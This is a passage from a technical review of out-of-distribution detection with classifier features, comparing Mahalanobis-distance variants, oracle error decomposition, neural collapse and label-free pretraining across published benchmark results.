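2. $A_S$ is the AUROC of the same distance on selected directions. The researchers ran principal component analysis on normal and unfamiliar features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result.
3. $A_O$ is the AUROC of an oracle, a linear probe trained with labelled anomalies.

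The detector's total error then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_S-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_O-A_S)}_{\text{other}}.$$

For example, if the three AUROCs were 78%, 89% and 94%, the detector's 22 points of error would consist of 6 from features that don't differ, 11 from irrelevant directions and 5 from other causes.

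Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle. The oracle still made many errors on ImageNet-OOD, so missing information also contributed to the error there. On Textures and iNaturalist, irrelevant directions caused a large share of the error.

Using fewer directions can help so much because, as argued earlier, a detector's edge shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. A ViT-S/16 has 384 features. Under the Gaussian model, the squared distance of a normal image has a standard deviation of about 28 over all 384 directions, but only 8 over 32. A new object that differs mainly in those 32 stands out much more clearly when the distance includes only them.

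The right directions depend on the anomaly. With the ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the distance better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but much worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. A user who doesn't know which anomalies will appear can't choose the directions in advance. The relative distance and ViM are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only normal data. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection with the ResNets, but with the transformers they made little difference or made it worse.

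Normal data can still partly guide the choice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, kept only the main directions of variation among the normal features, without looking at any anomalies. In convolutional networks trained on small images, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the distance was still not among the best scores in their study. Whether discarding the minor directions helps also depends on the kind of anomaly, since those were the directions that revealed defects in factory parts in the experiments of Rippel and colleagues.

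Training on example anomalies similarly does not reliably help a network detect different ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, meant for everything else, that contained only cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but it could not reliably put hamsters and mice there, because they are closer to porcupines. In a related test on CIFAR-10, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of stand-in anomalies. This improved its detection of most new categories but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories photographed or processed differently.

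### Dogs in the cat cluster

A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a classifier's features can lack the information needed to detect a new category. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 categories, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new images from these categories correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, a plot of the features' two main components showed almost complete overlap between dogs and cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

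A network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur, four legs and face, but dogs have all of these too. Nothing in the training rewarded the network for learning how a cat's face differs from a dog's.

The plot and the AUROC do not prove that the information was absent. The plot shows only two components of a 512-entry vector, and the AUROC is based on a distance, which can miss a difference that a trained classifier would detect. An oracle for this case would have shown whether the information was there, though with so much overlap it would probably not have done very well.

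### Larger networks

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images. They compared the oracle with the best of six standard scores: the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version, ViM, and three scores computed from the classifier's output.

On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly as the networks grew, and even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's error was above 5%. The best standard score performed worse than the oracle for every network, but choosing the feature directions with knowledge of the anomalies closed much of the gap. The features of larger networks therefore contain more information about what is new, but a general-purpose distance still uses that information poorly.

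Some of the apparent benefit of more pretraining comes from overlap between the pretraining and test data. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved with ImageNet accuracy up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, networks of similar accuracy could differ a good deal in detection. The best vision transformers and ConvNeXts did much better at detection with hardly any gain in accuracy. These networks had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so they had already seen the "new" categories. DINOv2's 142 million training images may also include some of these categories, though without labels.

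The detection scores in that comparison came from the classifier's highest class probability. When an ImageNet photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, the classifier may split its probability between the two labels, which lowers the highest one even though nothing in the photograph is unfamiliar. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did little better than guessing on striped surfaces from Textures, because the classifier often assigned a high probability to one class. Adding the highest probability to the Mahalanobis distance improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets.

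### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error "irreducible" and write that no method based on the features can avoid it. That claim is too strong, because the oracle is linear. Suppose the normal images form two equally large classes, and a single feature equals −1 for one class, 1 for the other, and 0 for all new objects. Every linear score ranks the new objects above one class and below the other, so its AUROC is 50%, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly. The class-by-class Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear, so it could in principle outperform the oracle, which is meant to be an upper limit. But a linear classifier is much more flexible with hundreds of features, and the best standard scores never outperformed it, so the oracle's error is still a useful estimate. A nonlinear oracle, such as the random forest that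 Garrepalli used on CIFAR-10, would have given a better estimate.

The oracle also uses only the penultimate layer. A layer can lose information about the image but cannot add any, so inputs that are indistinguishable in the last features may still be distinguishable in earlier ones. *TrustMix* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance after each block of a network and averages the distances. In deeper networks, this average gave a better signal than the last layer alone.

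In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about lost information. They combine nearest-neighbour distance on the last features with a Mahalanobis distance on the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. The second distance takes little compute because it needs only two numbers per layer. On near-OOD tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the combination had an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 90.6% for nearest neighbours alone. The earlier layers evidently contain useful information, but so far detectors have gained little from it on the hardest images.

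Changing the network can also reduce the error, as the scaling results show. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels rather than from any network, because an ImageNet photograph can have an object from outside the thousand categories in its background, and a person might then disagree with the label "normal". The 5% is best read as an estimate for one layer of one network on one test set. The dogs among the cats still matter, because a user who has only that network and reads only its last layer has little chance of detecting them.

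### Tight clusters and neural collapse

When training continues long enough, a classifier's last-layer features tend towards an arrangement called neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class cluster around their mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far from one another. With three classes, for example, the means form an equilateral triangle. The output weights line up with the means, so the classifier in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

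Tight clusters leave large gaps between them, which could make new objects easier to detect. But the network tightens a cluster by discarding differences within a class, and a new object may differ from the class in those same ways. If the "cat" features keep no information about face shape, a dog will end up in the middle of the cat cluster.

The evidence is divided on whether collapse helps detection. Harun and colleagues, whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, varied the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved detection but made the networks perform worse under changed conditions. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect on detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without an additional loss that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. The loss raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered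 the average AUROC on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and noise from 94.8% to 93.7%.

Ray's comparison is weak evidence. It used one training run for each version, and when Ray trained the version with the loss five times, its AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, not much less than the difference of 1.2. The detector also learned how to combine its scores from examples of house numbers and noise, two of the three things it then had to detect. (Leaving the house numbers out of that stage barely changed the average, so they may not have mattered much.)

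The same study supports using several layers. The AUROC was 93.7% with features from the second and fourth stages of the network and 92.7% with the fourth stage alone. Ray gives the difference as two points, measured from 94.8%, but the single-layer version apparently kept the additional loss. If so, the fair comparison is with 93.7%, and the difference is one point, which is again close to the variation between runs.

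Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use neural collapse to improve the score rather than the training. Their idea is to look at the distances to all the classes, not only the nearest. If $C$ class means all lie a distance $K$ apart, an image exactly at its own class mean has one squared distance of 0 and $C-1$ squared distances of $K^2$. The average of these is $(C-1)K^2/C$, and their variance is

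$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C} - \frac{(C-1)^2K^4}{C^2} = \frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

A new object at the centre of the triangle, by contrast, is equally far from every class, and the variance is zero. MahaVar therefore adds the variance to the *Mahalanobis++* score:

$$S(x) = -\min_k M_k(z) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[M_k(z)\big],$$

where a high value means familiar. Take two images that are both at a squared distance of 2 from their nearest class, with three other classes at squared distances of 10 for the first image and 4 for the second. The variances are 12 and 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the scores are −0.8 and about −1.9, so the second image looks less familiar even though the nearest distances are equal.

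On ImageNet, the variance term raised the average AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. The gain was about 1.2 points for both ResNet-50 and Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, but only 0.3 for ViT-B. Kim and Yoon suggest that ViT-B gained less because a thousand equally spaced means need at least 999 dimensions, and it has only 768 features. The variance by itself had an AUROC of only 59.9%.

Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ with a validation set of unfamiliar images, so the method does use some anomalies. On that set, raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 for the ResNet-50 lowered the AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. They also tried a version based on a ratio, which has no $\alpha$ to set. It did slightly better on the ResNet-50, at 88.4% compared with 88.2% for the version with $\alpha$, so the main idea probably doesn't depend on the tuning.

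### Which distance does best?

Janiak and colleagues used twelve transformers, and Kim and Yoon used ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B. Both studies tested many of the same scores on the same five sets of unfamiliar images: Textures, iNaturalist, NINCO, photographs of other objects from Open Images, and SSB-hard, which contains new categories close to those of ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better).

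| Score | Janiak and colleagues | Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Highest logit | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 63.1% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.2% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 37.2% | – |
| *Mahalanobis++* | 36.0% | 47.4% |
| Adjusted vector length | 35.3% | – |
| MahaVar | – | 44.7% |

*Mahalanobis++* beat the plain distance on average in both studies, but by 1.2 points in one and 15.5 in the other. ViM was slightly worse than the plain distance in one study and much better in the other. Both studies used the same images and the same measure, so the networks are the most likely cause of these differences. Many of the networks that Janiak and colleagues tested had been trained on much more than ImageNet, and their features may already have suited the plain distance.

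The averages also hide exceptions. *Mahalanobis++* reports consistent improvements across architectures and training methods, but for two vision transformers that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, Janiak and colleagues found that it made the FPR95 about three points worse. They treat the length correction as adjustable, replacing $z$ with

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}.$$

A vector of length 4 keeps its length at $\beta = 0$, shrinks to 2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and grows to 8 at $\beta = -0.5$. The best $\beta$ differed between networks and between sets of unfamiliar images. It was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

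Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ using only normal data. They measure the number of directions in which normal features vary within a small neighbourhood, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the main directions to the minor ones. Across networks, a lower product of these two numbers predicted better detection with the Mahalanobis distance. For a single network, they compute the product for a range of $\beta$ and choose the value at the curve's most pronounced turning point. This gave the 35.3% in the table, which is a small gain.

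Other scores vary much more between architectures. In Kim and Yoon's main comparison, the best methods on the ResNet-50 were ASH, which removes the weaker activations and rescales the rest, and SCALE, which only rescales. But on Swin-B and ViT-B, ASH had AUROCs of 23.2% and 22.7%, which means it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores to see whether one can predict the best score from the network. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a coarser version of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the normal data, and sorted the unfamiliar sets into near, middle and far by their distance in CLIP's features. In convolutional networks, simple scores from the logits did best on near sets, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the sets became more distant. In fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction errors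 and residuals like the one in ViM were among the best scores at every distance.

The ranking of the scores was related to how far the network had collapsed, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Measurements of collapse alone were enough to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new convolutional network. The average gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed score. But the method failed at the scale of ImageNet, where a random shortlist of the same length did about as well across 47 networks. *Mahalanobis++* was most often the best score there, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain distance. It is the most sensible default for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but users can't rely on it for every network.

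### Do labels matter?

Labels can shape a detector's features during pretraining and provide the class means used to compute the distance.

To judge the effect on pretraining, one can compare networks of the same design. Li and colleagues report the FPR95 of the highest class probability for many networks, including these:

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 77.4% | 66.2% |
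| ResNet-50 | DINO, no labels | 80.4% | 68.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet labels | 79.7% | 67.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | DINO, no labels | 76.1% | 61.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, captions | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | DINOv2, no labels | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Pretraining without labels was somewhat better for the ViT-S/16 and slightly worse for the ResNet-50, although the ResNet-50 did better without labels on iNaturalist, at 64.4% compared with 70.3%. Pretraining with labels therefore had no consistent advantage. The comparison covers only pretraining, because every network needed an output layer for ImageNet's categories before it could produce class probabilities.

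More labelled data often improved detection in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. With the Mahalanobis distance, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 45.7%, compared with 35.7% for one first trained on ImageNet-21K. Two other families of networks improved by about six points with additional labelled data, but a fourth, EVA02, got three points worse. Some of the gains may again come from training on the new categories. ImageNet accuracy predicted detection poorly, since networks that were more than ten points more accurate often detected new categories no better. With the relative distance, some networks trained on ImageNet-21K without fine-tuning on ImageNet matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

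The effect of captions is harder to isolate because the CLIP and DINOv2 networks in the table also differ in size and training images. On *Textures*, with the architecture fixed at ViT-B/16, the FPR95 was 65.7% with CLIP, 58.6% with ImageNet labels and 53.1% with DINO. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) controls for more by training CLIP and DINO on the same images with the same settings. The two were about equally good at classifying ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but CLIP was clearly better at telling car models apart. CLIP's features also responded more to object categories and to writing in the picture. This might help a detector notice a new model of car, but the study tested classification, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

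Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, removed labels from the distance as well. They took features from DINOv3, which learned without labels, and fitted a single Gaussian to all the normal images. The AUROCs rose with the size of the network on three of these four tests:

| Normal and unfamiliar images | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
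|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes, SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

A single mean worked well here even with 200 classes, although it had failed with Dietterich and Guyer's classifier, where it fell in the empty space between tight clusters. The difference is probably because DINOv3 was not trained to separate labelled classes, so its features leave less empty space in the middle. The ImageNet results are not directly comparable with Kim and Yoon's, which used all thousand classes.

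*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that detectors without labels do poorly on what it calls adjacent data, unfamiliar images that lie close to the normal ones. A detector built on CLIP did better, which the paper attributes to labels in CLIP's pretraining data. Both findings make sense if performance depends on whether the network has learned the relevant distinctions, from labels or otherwise. A network trained without labels on a small normal set is unlikely to learn them, but one trained on a vast range of pictures may do so even without labels.

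Barkley and colleagues found a similar but less regular pattern in text. When the task was to detect requests that a digital assistant cannot handle, the single-Gaussian distance had an AUROC of 79.1% with the older language model BERT and 90.3% with the newer Qwen3-4B. When the normal data were film reviews and the unfamiliar texts came from other sources, BERT did slightly better than Qwen3-4B, with 96.5% compared with 95.1%.

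Barkley and colleagues also compared the distance with a more elaborate score from a small diffusion model trained on the same features. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the average difference between the two shrank from 9.3 points with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.5 with the largest. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as features improve. But two detectors can perform similarly and both fall short of what the features allow. With the largest DINOv2, Li and colleagues found that none of the six standard scores came close to the performance of a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the right directions.
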